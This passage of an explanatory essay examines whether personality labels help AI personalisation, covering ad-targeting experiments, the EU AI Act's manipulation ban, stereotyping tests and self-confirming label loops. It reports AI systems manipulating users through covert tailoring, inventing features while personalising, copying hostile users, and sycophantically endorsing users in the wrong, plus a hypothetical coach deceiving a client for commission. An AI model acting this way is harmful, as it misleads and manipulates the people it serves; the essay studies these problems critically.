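If targeting did work, telling people about it might protect them. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 participants, all with openness scores in the top or bottom 30%. They took political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to estimate how well each ad's text would appeal to people high or low in openness. Each participant rated five ads that didn't fit their personality, five that did, and five more that did but were shown behind a warning. In the later experiments, the warning was that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

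| Experiment | Not targeted | Targeted | Targeted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The figures are average ratings of persuasiveness on a five-point scale. Targeted ads scored 0.15 to 0.21 points higher, and the warning reduced this advantage only slightly. The reduction was statistically significant only in the third experiment, and in all three it was too small to matter in practice by the researchers' own standard. In one of the 2024 ChatGPT experiments, telling people that an AI had written ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

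Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have read the warning as a recommendation, since it told them that the ad suited them. Participants also knew that the personality data came from a survey they had agreed to take, so they had less reason to resent its use than someone whose data a company had collected secretly. The ratings can't show whether a warning would make people less likely to click, share or vote. The researchers also left out the middle 40% of openness scores, so they tested targeting where it had the best chance of working.

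### Can an invalid profile manipulate anyone?

One could argue that the weakness of personality profiles protects users from manipulation. A manipulator has to know a person's vulnerabilities to exploit them. If an archetype or an inferred DISC style contains almost no information about her, it can't reveal them, so a system that relies on it can't manipulate her.

Software that mislabels a calm person as a worrier will send them frightening messages, which are less likely to work on them. Even a correct label makes messages only slightly more persuasive, according to Perla and colleagues. An advertiser that reaches millions of people could still profit from a very small effect, but targeting has no effect unless the profile contains some information about the person.

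A product that uses an invalid personality profile isn't necessarily harmless, because people may be persuaded by the belief that it understands them. Suppose a career coach tells an accountant that its analysis has revealed a hidden need for independence, and that people like her thrive in a particular training programme. Even if the analysis is worthless, the Barnum effect may lead her to believe that the coach understands her, and so to trust its recommendation. If the coach's owner earns a commission on the programme, an invalid profile has helped to mislead her. The experiments above varied whether the message fitted the person, but didn't directly test what happens when a company falsely claims that it does.

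Covert tailoring is also a problem, whether or not it is accurate. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people debated a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot through a virtual-reality headset. In some conversations, the chatbot received readings of the person's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before people knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the readings than when it didn't. Across the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers told people about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also explain the drop.

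The experiment had a very small sample and used heart rate rather than personality, but a gap in its design is relevant here. The ordinary chatbot had neither the heart rate readings nor the instructions to adapt, and no chatbot received another person's readings. The chatbot with the readings and instructions asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might have been more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. A false personality profile could work in the same way, by leading a model to adopt a more forceful style that works on most people. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* investigates the problem of software writing to a crude idea of a trait or topic. Such software might occasionally succeed for the same reason.

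An assistant can also persuade without a profile, as the generic messages in the political experiments did. Targeted political messages raise a further problem, however accurate the profiles are. Carrella and colleagues point out that a party can promise different things to different voters, and opponents can't challenge promises they never see.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on transparency, and Carrella and colleagues see their results as a reason to doubt that approach. But since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, under conditions that exclude most ordinary persuasion. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead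 them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again with a threshold of significant harm. Personality isn't on that list, so a company that targeted people for being neurotic would fall mainly under the first ban, unless the trait was part of a disability or the targeting also exploited something like debt.

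The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission reads the law. Under the guidelines, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself, but one of their examples of a manipulative technique is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or vulnerabilities and influences their choices to the point of significant harm.

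Under these rules, an ad that uses a worthless profile and changes nobody's behaviour would probably escape the ban, whatever the advertiser intended, because it is unlikely to cause the required harm. Falsely claiming insight into someone's personality could be more serious, since the ban covers deception as well as manipulation. Under the Act's recitals, a provider need not intend significant harm if the manipulation causes it. If the career coach's invented analysis led the accountant to resign and spend her savings on the programme, the lost money might well count as significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that the deception had seriously impaired her decision, which would be difficult if she already wanted to leave.

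## Tests of how models stereotype users given a personality label

An assistant that relies on a personality category is stereotyping only when it lets assumptions about the category replace evidence about the person. If it knows only that a questionnaire labelled an accountant an introvert, it can reasonably guess that she wouldn't enjoy hosting a conference. But it is stereotyping her if it still steers her towards solitary work after she has written that she loves running client workshops.

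The weight an assistant gives a label should depend on the label's accuracy. Suppose a user's messages make it 90% likely that she is sociable, or odds of 9 to 1. Software that is right 57% of the time, as in the earlier example, then labels her an introvert. It gives that label to 57% of introverts and 43% of extraverts, so if its errors are independent of what she wrote, the odds fall to 9 × .43/.57, or about 6.8 to 1. The assistant should still be 87% sure that she is sociable, and its advice should hardly change.

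*The Personalization Mirage* measures how often models make unsupported assumptions about users when given facts about them rather than personality labels. Twelve models received three facts about each invented user and then wrote, for example, a dating profile or a description of the user's flat. On average, 10.5% of their claims about users were stereotypes based on occupation or demographics, and 31.1% had no basis at all. Together, these made up 44.8% of claims about users who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 37.0% of claims about users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. Details that contradict a stereotype therefore seem to reduce unsupported assumptions only slightly.

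### How a short label brings in a popular picture

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of introverts and INFPs, in sources such as research papers, career guides, fiction and jokes. When "introvert" appears in a prompt, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever usually accompanies the word. Some of these associations reflect real correlations, such as a liking for smaller gatherings. The rest come from a popular image of introverts as people who love books and prefer to work alone, and the label gives the model no way to distinguish the two kinds.

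Models can also exaggerate correlations that exist in real people. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 Big Five questions and asked them to predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and resilience. The models correctly predicted which characteristics go together, but every model overstated how closely. Gemini 2.5's correlations were about 1.42 times as strong as the real ones. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a review, also notes that simulated people show much larger correlations between personality traits than real people do.

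Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out random errors in people's answers. The numbers fit this explanation, because correcting for error in two questionnaires with reliabilities of .70 multiplies the correlation between them by 1/.70, or 1.43. But an assistant has only the user's error-prone score, so it should use the weaker, uncorrected correlation. In the earlier example of conscientiousness and job performance, treating the .25 correlation as .36 would raise the estimated chance of above-average performance from 60% to 65%. That error is small, but a model given only the word "conscientious", without the score, could exaggerate more.

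In their written reasoning, the models also condensed the 20 answers into a short personality summary and then predicted from that summary. A model may therefore create its own crude labels even when a developer stores detailed scores to avoid them.

### Stereotypes about the topic

In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) asked GPT-4 to write pairs of messages, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. In the first of three experiments, 189 people in China compared messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines. Each pair was tailored to either openness or conscientiousness, and people preferred messages that matched their personality in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait.

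The wording of GPT-4's text may explain this result. The prompt described highly open readers as artistic, among other things, and GPT-4 called the watch "a timepiece of art" but wrote little about its functions. The version for less open readers covered health data, calls and payments. Xu and colleagues argue that the model uses trait adjectives as cues for style and doesn't work out what would persuade people with those traits.

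In the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same core features in both versions. Matching effects appeared in nearly every comparison, and in 16 of 18 comparisons in a third experiment with new topics. Each experiment used different participants, so the fixed content may not explain all the improvement. Still, it seems sensible to let a label change how an assistant presents the facts but not which facts it includes.

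Topics have stereotypes too. People in the third experiment preferred the extraverted message about a music festival by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, whatever their own personality. The largest matching effect for any topic was 0.68. If the more and less extraverted halves of the sample differed by that much, each half would be 0.34 from the average, so even the less extraverted half would prefer the extraverted message by about 0.3. A festival organiser choosing between the two messages would therefore do better to send everyone the extraverted one. The experiments didn't include a generic message, so they don't show that either version works better than an ordinary advertisement.

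### Expressive and quiet users

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested what models do with a label during a practical task. Language models played both the customers, who each had a high or low level of one Big Five trait, and the assistants that helped them book restaurants or hotels. An assistant received either no personality information, an instruction to adapt to what the customer's behaviour revealed, or the customer's trait and a description of it. The experiment used three models and produced 9,000 conversations, which two other models judged.

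The table shows six of the ten traits. Visibility is how clearly the customer displayed the trait, from 0 to 5. Adaptation is how much the label raised a five-point rating of how well the assistant's manner suited the trait. The last two columns show how often the judges thought the customer would prefer each assistant to one with no personality information, and how often the reverse. The rest were ties.

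| Customer's trait | Visibility | Extra adaptation with label | Label preferred / no information preferred | Behaviour preferred / no information preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 4.9 | 2.72 | 73% / 26% | 60% / 36% |
| High openness | 4.8 | 2.36 | 82% / 17% | 59% / 39% |
| Disagreeable | 4.6 | 1.88 | 32% / 68% | 55% / 44% |
| Emotionally stable | 3.1 | 0.05 | 52% / 39% | 59% / 31% |
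| Introverted | 1.0 | 0.35 | 38% / 55% | 62% / 30% |
| Low openness | 0.1 | 0.11 | 42% / 49% | 55% / 34% |

Labels mostly helped when the customer's behaviour already showed the trait. Across all ten traits, the label's advantage over no information correlated at .69 with how visible the trait was in the customer's behaviour. Assistants barely changed their manner for introverted or emotionally stable customers, even when they had the label. Adapting to the customer's behaviour worked better than no information for every trait.

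The simulated introverts wrote only seven or eight words per turn, and the judges detected their introversion no more often than chance. The assistant's label therefore matched nothing in the customers' messages, much as a wrong label would. A label could still be useful if real introverts have preferences that don't show while they book a table, but this experiment couldn't detect that. The result for stable customers may also be less of a failure than it looks, because a calm booking assistant probably suits them already.

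Disagreeable customers were an exception to the pattern. Their trait was obvious, but the label still did harm by leading Qwen3 and Gemini to copy the customer's hostility. GPT-4o did not copy it.

For some expressive customers, the label worked better than behaviour alone. Judges preferred it by 69% to 29% for customers high in openness. But the label also lowered the assistant's truthfulness rating for these customers from 4.56 to 3.95 out of 5, with a similar drop for extraverts. An assistant trying hard to be exciting may invent attractions the restaurant doesn't have.

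### Labels that help a model infer preferences

The best evidence in favour of labels comes from *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether personality could help a model infer preferences that a user had never stated. For example, someone who finds parties draining and avoids small talk might prefer a small pottery class to a networking event. The dataset has 1,200 invented preferences, spread evenly over high and low levels of the Big Five traits, each with a four-option multiple-choice question. The table shows how often a small model, Gemma-3-4B, chose the intended answer.

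| Information about the user | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Five preferences reflecting various traits | 29% |
| Five preferences reflecting the relevant trait | 63% |
| The same five preferences, with trait labels | 76% |
| Trait labels without the preferences | 38% |

Labels raised the model's score by 13 percentage points over what it achieved from the user's own words alone. Most personality products lack this kind of incremental evidence. But the benefit may be smaller for stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% from relevant preferences without labels, which left almost no room for improvement.

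When the model had the labels but not the user's stated preferences, its accuracy was 100% for high openness and 98% for high extraversion, but 0% for low extraversion and low agreeableness. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong answers for the last two groups. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards answers that sound positive. When the model had both the preferences and the labels, its accuracy for low extraversion was 90%, so the stated preferences prevented the error.

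The dataset also makes personality look more useful than it is. The researchers generated each preference and its correct answer around the same trait, so the trait always connected them, but personality only weakly predicts real people's choices. Fifteen people did check the material, and they approved of 91% of the intended answers for their own strongest trait. However, a product would also have to find the relevant preferences in a long, unlabelled history. A search tool the researchers trained to do this raised accuracy only from 30% to 43%.

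### When models play every part

When one language model plays the user, a second replies and a third judges the replies, a stereotype they share can look like successful personalisation. Suppose all three associate introversion with wanting short answers. The first writes brief messages when playing an introvert, the second shortens its replies and the third judges them a good fit, even if real introverts like long written explanations.

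In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 play both the person looking for a film and the system recommending one, and GPT-4o judged whether the person's assigned traits came through. They simulated users because recruiting people with varied personalities is slow and expensive. *BlossomPsy* (2026), which describes an MBTI assessment system, gives a similar reason for adding simulated participants, but it keeps human volunteers as the main reference and acknowledges that simulated answers may lack the ambiguity of real ones.

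A simulated user can also behave in ways its designer didn't intend. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulated shoppers with a trait that should control only how long they browse. The trait also affected what they liked, which distorted the satisfaction scores that developers use to judge a recommendation system.

There is some evidence that models' assessments can match each other more closely than they match people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings by other models but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. The study also tested how models describe themselves,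 not how they describe users.

Other checks of model judges are more reassuring. In *PERSONA* (2026), model judges' ratings of how strongly a text expressed a trait correlated above .87 with those of human experts. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had people judge 175 pairs of booking conversations, and they agreed with the model judges more often (59%) than with each other (47%). But human observers can share the models' stereotype of introverts. To find out what helps actual introverts, researchers would need them to take part in the conversations and say what helped.

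### Changing only the label

In a paired-prompt test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, changing one detail about the user. The closest existing test for personality labels is in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), a study of social advice. In one scenario, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The researchers generated 120 variations of this scenario and added a statement that the user was introverted or extraverted.

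The label significantly changed the advice of all six models. The effect sizes (φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables) ranged from .23 for Llama 4 Scout to .61 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If half of the answers recommended going home, a φ of .61 would mean about 80% of one group and 20% of the other got that advice. But the label was clearly relevant to this question, and a user who mentions being introverted may want the assistant to take it into account. Wohn and colleagues point out that a difference between answers doesn't by itself establish harm.

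None of the experiments described here changes only the user's personality type and compares the model's advice on careers, money or health. A test for the accountant could use this message: "I'm bored with accountancy. The best part of my week is training new clients. Should I apply to lead the training team or move into data analysis?" Researchers would send it 200 times with no type, 200 times with INTJ in the profile and 200 times with ESFP. They would then repeat the test without the sentence about training clients.

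Suppose that, without that sentence, the model recommends the training job to 30% of INTJs and 70% of ESFPs. The label has a large influence, but the model has little else to go on. With the sentence, suppose it recommends the job to 90% of users with no type. If the figure for INTJs is 87%, the model has given more weight to her own words than to the label. If it is 60%, the model is stereotyping her, because it has put the label ahead of direct evidence about what she enjoys. With 200 answers per group, the margin of error on that 30-point gap is about 8 points.

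Even the 60% result wouldn't prove harm, since some people might be happier in data analysis. To show harm, researchers would have to follow real users, or at least have careers advisers judge, without seeing the labels, whether the answers left out good options. Harm is easier to show when the right answer doesn't depend on personality. Someone with sudden, severe chest pain needs urgent medical help whether or not she is a worrier. If adding "high neuroticism" to her profile made a model less likely to recommend that help, the label would have put her at risk. Nor should a model drop a warning about expensive debt because the user is labelled "spontaneous".

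### Labels as clues to gender, culture or disability

A personality label may also lead a model to assume other things about a user. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 simulated sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to match each set, specifying details such as gender, race and politics. They then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, an old name for a trait that covers hostility and impulsiveness rather than psychosis. The share of GPT-4o's characters who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%, and the share with progressive politics from 35% to 98%.

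The assumptions depended on the model. GPT-3.5 made about 90% of its characters women and almost none non-binary, whatever the psychoticism score. Culture depended less on the label than on a default, as 99% of GPT-4o's original characters were white. These were older models, and the instructions forced the models to specify each characteristic. The results show that personality answers can trigger assumptions about identity, but they do not show that those assumptions affect advice.

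Wohn and colleagues also provide evidence about advice, but the label they tested was a disability and the stereotype was a personality trait. When users said they were autistic, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 74.4% of its answers, compared with 15.5% when the user didn't mention autism. For Claude, autism and introversion tended to change the advice most in the same scenarios, with a correlation of .55. The match was much weaker for some other models and stereotypes, so the models weren't simply treating "autistic" as another word for "introverted".

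The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic adults about the results. Some found the cautious advice supportive, but others found it infantilising and worried it would discourage people from meeting others.

A paired-prompt test could also check whether a model infers a user's gender from an MBTI letter. The MBTI once used sex to break ties between T and F, and a model may have learned a similar association. Researchers could compare the advice given to T and F profiles with and without a statement of the user's gender. If stating the gender made the gap in advice much smaller, the model had probably been using the letter to guess it.

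### MBTI results in South Korean hiring

People also worry about being judged by type. DIODEO's *MBTI 대체로 믿지만, 취업할 땐 NO* (2022), a South Korean news article, reports that some companies had begun giving job applicants the MBTI or asking for their results. In a survey of 612 students, workers and jobseekers, 75% mostly or completely trusted MBTI results, but 61.3% opposed using them in hiring. Of those opposed, 81.1% feared prejudice against particular types, and 53.3% thought applicants could fake the type an employer wanted.

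The survey documents the practice and the fear of discrimination, but it didn't measure whether employers rejected qualified people because of their type. Measuring that would take a human version of the paired-prompt test, in which employers received applications that were identical except for the four-letter code. Even then, a language model might favour different types than employers do, or none.

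## Evidence on labels that confirm themselves

A wrong label can change the evidence about a user as well as the advice she gets. Suppose an assistant has labelled the accountant an introvert, although her extraversion is about average. She might believe the label and start turning down invitations. The assistant might suggest so many solitary projects that she takes some up, and it might then count them as signs of introversion. Or she might approve of a flattering description of quiet, thoughtful people, and her approval might train the software to keep describing her that way.

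In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that makes itself true. Only the acceptance loop in the table has to work this way, because the shaping and approval loops can make a label look well supported without any change in the user.

| Loop | How the label gains support | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The user believes the label and acts on it | People who get a random label later behave more in line with it than people who get a different one |
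| Shaping | Tailored answers change what the user does, and the system counts the change as proof | The user behaves differently when the system stops tailoring, and its certainty comes mostly from tailored conversations |
| Approval | Users reward flattering labels, and training favours whatever users reward | Labels become more flattering with each round of training but no more accurate on an outside test |

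### Users who accept a label

People easily accept descriptions of their personality. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.3, and only five students gave less than 4. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the statements as true, and 34 of the 39 agreed with one that described them as extroverted at times and introverted at others.

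The students also trusted the questionnaire, although it had not been used to write the sketch. Even the most sceptical student, who accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, gave the questionnaire a 4. Classroom tests still produce this result. According to an abstract posted by IFP (2024), a New York University site that lists new research, 85% of students in one class rated a fake test as effective and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

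Forer gave nobody a genuine profile, so his experiment doesn't show whether people can tell a real one from a fake. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed later studies that help answer that question. In one, people rated vague feedback as more accurate than their real results from an established personality test, but when asked, they also rated it as less individual, recognising that it would fit other people. Most studies also found that people accept a description more readily when it is favourable, or when they hear that it was written specifically for them. Both conditions apply when an AI coach writes a pleasant profile from a user's own messages.

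People can find false feedback convincing even when it is credited to an AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people filled in fictitious astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. Each person then read invented predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI, to astrology and to personality psychology. The estimated validity rating for a favourable AI prediction was 5.1 out of 7 for a typical participant. Predictions credited to personality psychology scored about the same, and those credited to astrology scored 0.66 points lower. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever the supposed source. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a related paper, links this tendency to rate favourable predictions as more valid to the Barnum effect.

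There is less evidence that personality descriptions change people than that people believe them, but some studies have found that feedback affects how people see themselves. Walther and colleagues (2011) asked people to present themselves in a way that emphasised one personality characteristic, then gave them feedback, which changed how they saw their own personality. A 2025 paper in Brotzeller's dissertation, which is about feedback that contradicts people's self-image, found that reflection leads to change. If so, a coach that asks the accountant to think about why she is an introvert may influence her more than a quiz result she reads once.

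Some evidence also suggests that people change what they do because they think an AI has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes a game in which players could take two boxes or only the second. The first box held a dollar. Players were told that the second held three dollars if an AI had predicted they would leave the first box behind, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Even so, 41% of players gave up the dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the second box. No AI had made a prediction, so the players were responding to the idea that one could.

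A decision about a dollar in a game is very different from a decision about a career. The players also didn't know what the AI had supposedly predicted, whereas a personality label tells the user what to expect of herself. The missing experiment would assign people types at random and then follow their behaviour, preferably with ratings from friends who didn't know the assigned type. Questionnaires alone could mislead, because a person who had learned to call herself an introvert might give more introverted answers and still go to as many parties as before.

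### Conversations that shift self-descriptions

*AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how chatbots affect self-image. In it, 92 American adults rated themselves on 20 traits, each from 0 to 100%, then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. Half of them discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest discussed topics such as why cats are popular online. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the results.

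After the conversation, people's self-ratings were closer to the AI's. The effect size was 0.51, meaning that the average shift was about half the standard deviation of the shifts, but the change was smaller than this suggests. For people who discussed personal topics, the total distance between their ratings and the AI's across all 20 traits fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or about 1.8 percentage points per trait. The fall was smaller and not statistically significant for the other group. Of those who discussed personal topics, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

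People who took more turns in the conversation shifted more, with a correlation of .245, or about 6% of the variance. Participants could stop at any time after the first five minutes, so those who were enjoying themselves may have both stayed longer and shifted more. Li and colleagues say they haven't shown that length causes the shift. They also describe the changes as short-term and didn't check whether any lasted beyond the day.

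Another explanation is that a friendly chat about one's dreams puts people in a good mood. If GPT-4o rated itself as cheerful and kind, people who felt a little better about themselves would have rated themselves more like it, even if its personality had no influence on them. Repeating the experiment with a gloomy or reserved chatbot would separate the two explanations.

The experiment used no personality types. Its main result was that participants' self-descriptions became more alike because they all talked to the same AI, which counts against a simple version of the loop in which labels confirm themselves. To confirm an "introvert" label, the assistant would have to behave like an introvert with the users it had labelled introverts.

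Models may mirror users without being instructed to. In *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, researchers ran 2,940 simulated conversations and found that the model Gemma 2 took on the user's style, such as an ironic or diplomatic one. *Chameleon LLMs*, by Xing, Niu and Srivastava, also used simulated users and found that chatbots' measured traits shifted during conversations. Users may enjoy the resemblance. Jones describes another 2026 experiment in which 64% of participants felt more engaged with an AI that mirrored their Big Five profile than with one that showed the opposite profile.

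If the accountant and the assistant each move part of the way towards the other, though, they meet somewhere in between, so these findings together don't imply a runaway loop. Her behaviour would become more extreme only if the assistant exaggerated the patterns it detected. It might, given the models that overstated correlations between personality and other characteristics, but none of these studies combined a real user, an exaggerating model and a label that the system kept updating.

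### Predictions that become more accurate

A system can also improve its accuracy by changing the options people have. In their last experiment, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play the box game for five rounds and told them after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI made the same prediction for each player every time. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, and someone who saw only those figures might conclude that it was learning about the players.

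The improvement came from the group in which the AI always predicted that players would take both boxes. The second box was always empty for them, so many learned not to rely on it. This was a sensible response to the payoffs and didn't require them to see themselves differently. Similarly, an assistant that only suggests solitary projects could become more accurate about the accountant because she can't accept suggestions it never makes. Some players also kept trusting the AI after it had been wrong every time. In the final round, 30.6% of that group still left the dollar behind, twice the share in an earlier experiment where chance filled the box.

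Recommendation systems can create a similar feedback loop. PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* describes an experiment in which software tracked the features people clicked on while learning about unfamiliar items, then chose new items that made it easier to continue the same pattern. The software's choices therefore partly shaped the clicks it recorded.

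Being assessed can change people's behaviour before any tailoring starts. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* summarises twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, in which people who knew that an AI was assessing them changed how they presented themselves to suit what they thought it would favour. Software profiles of job applicants may therefore reflect the applicants' beliefs about the software as well as their personalities.

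### How a system becomes 99% sure of a wrong label

A simple model shows how quickly the shaping loop could work. Suppose the accountant behaves like an introvert in half of her conversations with an assistant, for example by asking for something she can do alone. The assistant assumes that introverts behave this way in 60% of conversations and extraverts in 40%. It starts out 60% sure that she is an introvert and tailors its answers to match, which raises the share of introvert-like conversations to 60%.

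The calculation is easiest in odds. A certainty of 60% means odds of .6/.4, or 1.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each introvert-like conversation multiplies the odds by .6/.4, which is also 1.5, and each extravert-like one divides them by 1.5. A typical run of 50 conversations has 30 of the first kind and 20 of the second, so ten multiplications are left over:

odds = 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰ = 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86

Odds of 86 to 1 are a probability of about 99%, but the accountant hasn't changed. If the tailoring stopped, she would behave like an introvert half of the time, as she did at the start.

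The mistake is treating her behaviour as independent of the assistant's answers. The 60% and 40% figures describe people nobody is steering. If tailoring adds ten percentage points for everyone, steered introverts would have introvert-like conversations 70% of the time and steered extraverts 50%. Each introvert-like conversation should then multiply the odds that she is an introvert by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each extravert-like one by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. For the same 30 introvert-like and 20 extravert-like conversations, the odds are now 1.5 × 1.4³⁰ × 0.6²⁰, or about 1.3.

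| 50 typical conversations | Introvert-like | Certainty of "introvert" |
|---|---|---|
| No tailoring | 25 | 60% |
| Tailoring, which the system ignores | 30 | 99% |
| Tailoring, which the system allows for | 30 | 57% |

The system also wrongly treats her as either an introvert or an extravert. She is halfway between the two, so her conversations are like coin tosses, and a chance run of similar ones can look like strong evidence for one type. Even without tailoring, about a quarter of users like her would get a label to which the system assigned a probability of at least 95%, some as introverts and some as extraverts. Tailoring raises the share confidently labelled as introverts from 16% to 67%.

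A real assistant might also switch its tailoring whenever its best guess about the user changed, and early luck would then decide the label. The assistant starts one step above even odds that the user is an introvert, and the chance that it ever falls back to even is .4/.6, or two-thirds. From there, either label is equally likely. Over a long enough period, two-thirds of identical users would be labelled introverts and one-third extraverts, with each label seemingly confirmed.

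Developers could expose the problem by leaving a random fifth of conversations untailored. Typically, five out of ten of those would be introvert-like, so a system that updated its certainty only on them would stay at 60%. One user has too few conversations to show that tailoring is changing her behaviour, because reliably distinguishing a 60% rate of introvert-like conversations from a 50% rate takes about 400 tailored and 400 untailored conversations. A company could collect that many from 40 users with the same label. The test would miss any habit that carried over from the tailored conversations into the untailored ones.

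Companies can also check labels by asking users. If the system is 99% sure of each label in a large group, about one in a hundred should be wrong, so if a third of those users rejected their label, the company would know that the certainty was inflated. How the system uses a correction also matters. Suppose an extravert is nine times as likely as an introvert to reject the label "introvert". At the start, a rejection would reduce the system's certainty from 60% to 14%. After 50 conversations, it would reduce it only from 99% to 91%, because the system would still be counting earlier evidence that it had largely produced itself. A correction should therefore make the system discard that evidence. The memory rule described earlier, which keeps an entry until a new message directly contradicts it, at least responds to a clear objection, but it doesn't help users who never see the label.

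### Approval as a training signal

The best evidence on approval comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the human advisers. On forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

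The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people described a real conflict in their lives to a chatbot that either supported them or disapproved of what they had done. After eight turns, those with the supportive chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to try to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Some of the gap may reflect dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as support.

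Cheng and colleagues didn't test personality typologies, and no model in their experiments learned from the participants' ratings. They argue that training on user satisfaction has probably made models more sycophantic, which is plausible, but they infer this from what users prefer. Extending the argument to personality labels would also require evidence that users reward the label itself, or answers that depend on it, strongly enough to affect what the system stores.

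People in Lee and colleagues' experiment judged favourable predictions more valid than unfavourable ones, so a company that chose its type descriptions by user rating would tend to end up with favourable ones. ChatGPT's "Navigator", for instance, is a label few people would object to. Psychologists have faced the same incentive. Dickson and Kelly cite evidence that clients praise vague, general interpretations more than specific, accurate ones, and that this praise can encourage clinicians to write vague ones.

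However, models can produce flattering profiles without any feedback from users, so a flattering profile doesn't prove that there is an approval loop. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 20 office workers' communication styles from their meetings and chats. The model consistently overrated socially desirable traits. To detect the loop, a company would have to let users' ratings influence the labels of one random group but not another, then check both sets of labels against something the users hadn't rated, such as colleagues' descriptions of them.

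Telling users about flattery may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them. Warnings about targeted political ads have a similarly weak effect.

### Why a label may not stick

People don't accept everything they hear about themselves. Dickson and Kelly object to the common view that the Barnum effect proves people gullible. People accept many Barnum statements because those statements are true of nearly everyone, and when feedback is specific, they can often tell whether it is true. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, concluded that people accept personality feedback for both rational and irrational reasons. The accountant can therefore reject a concrete, checkable claim, such as that she avoids speaking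 in meetings, more easily than a label that calls her a deep thinker.

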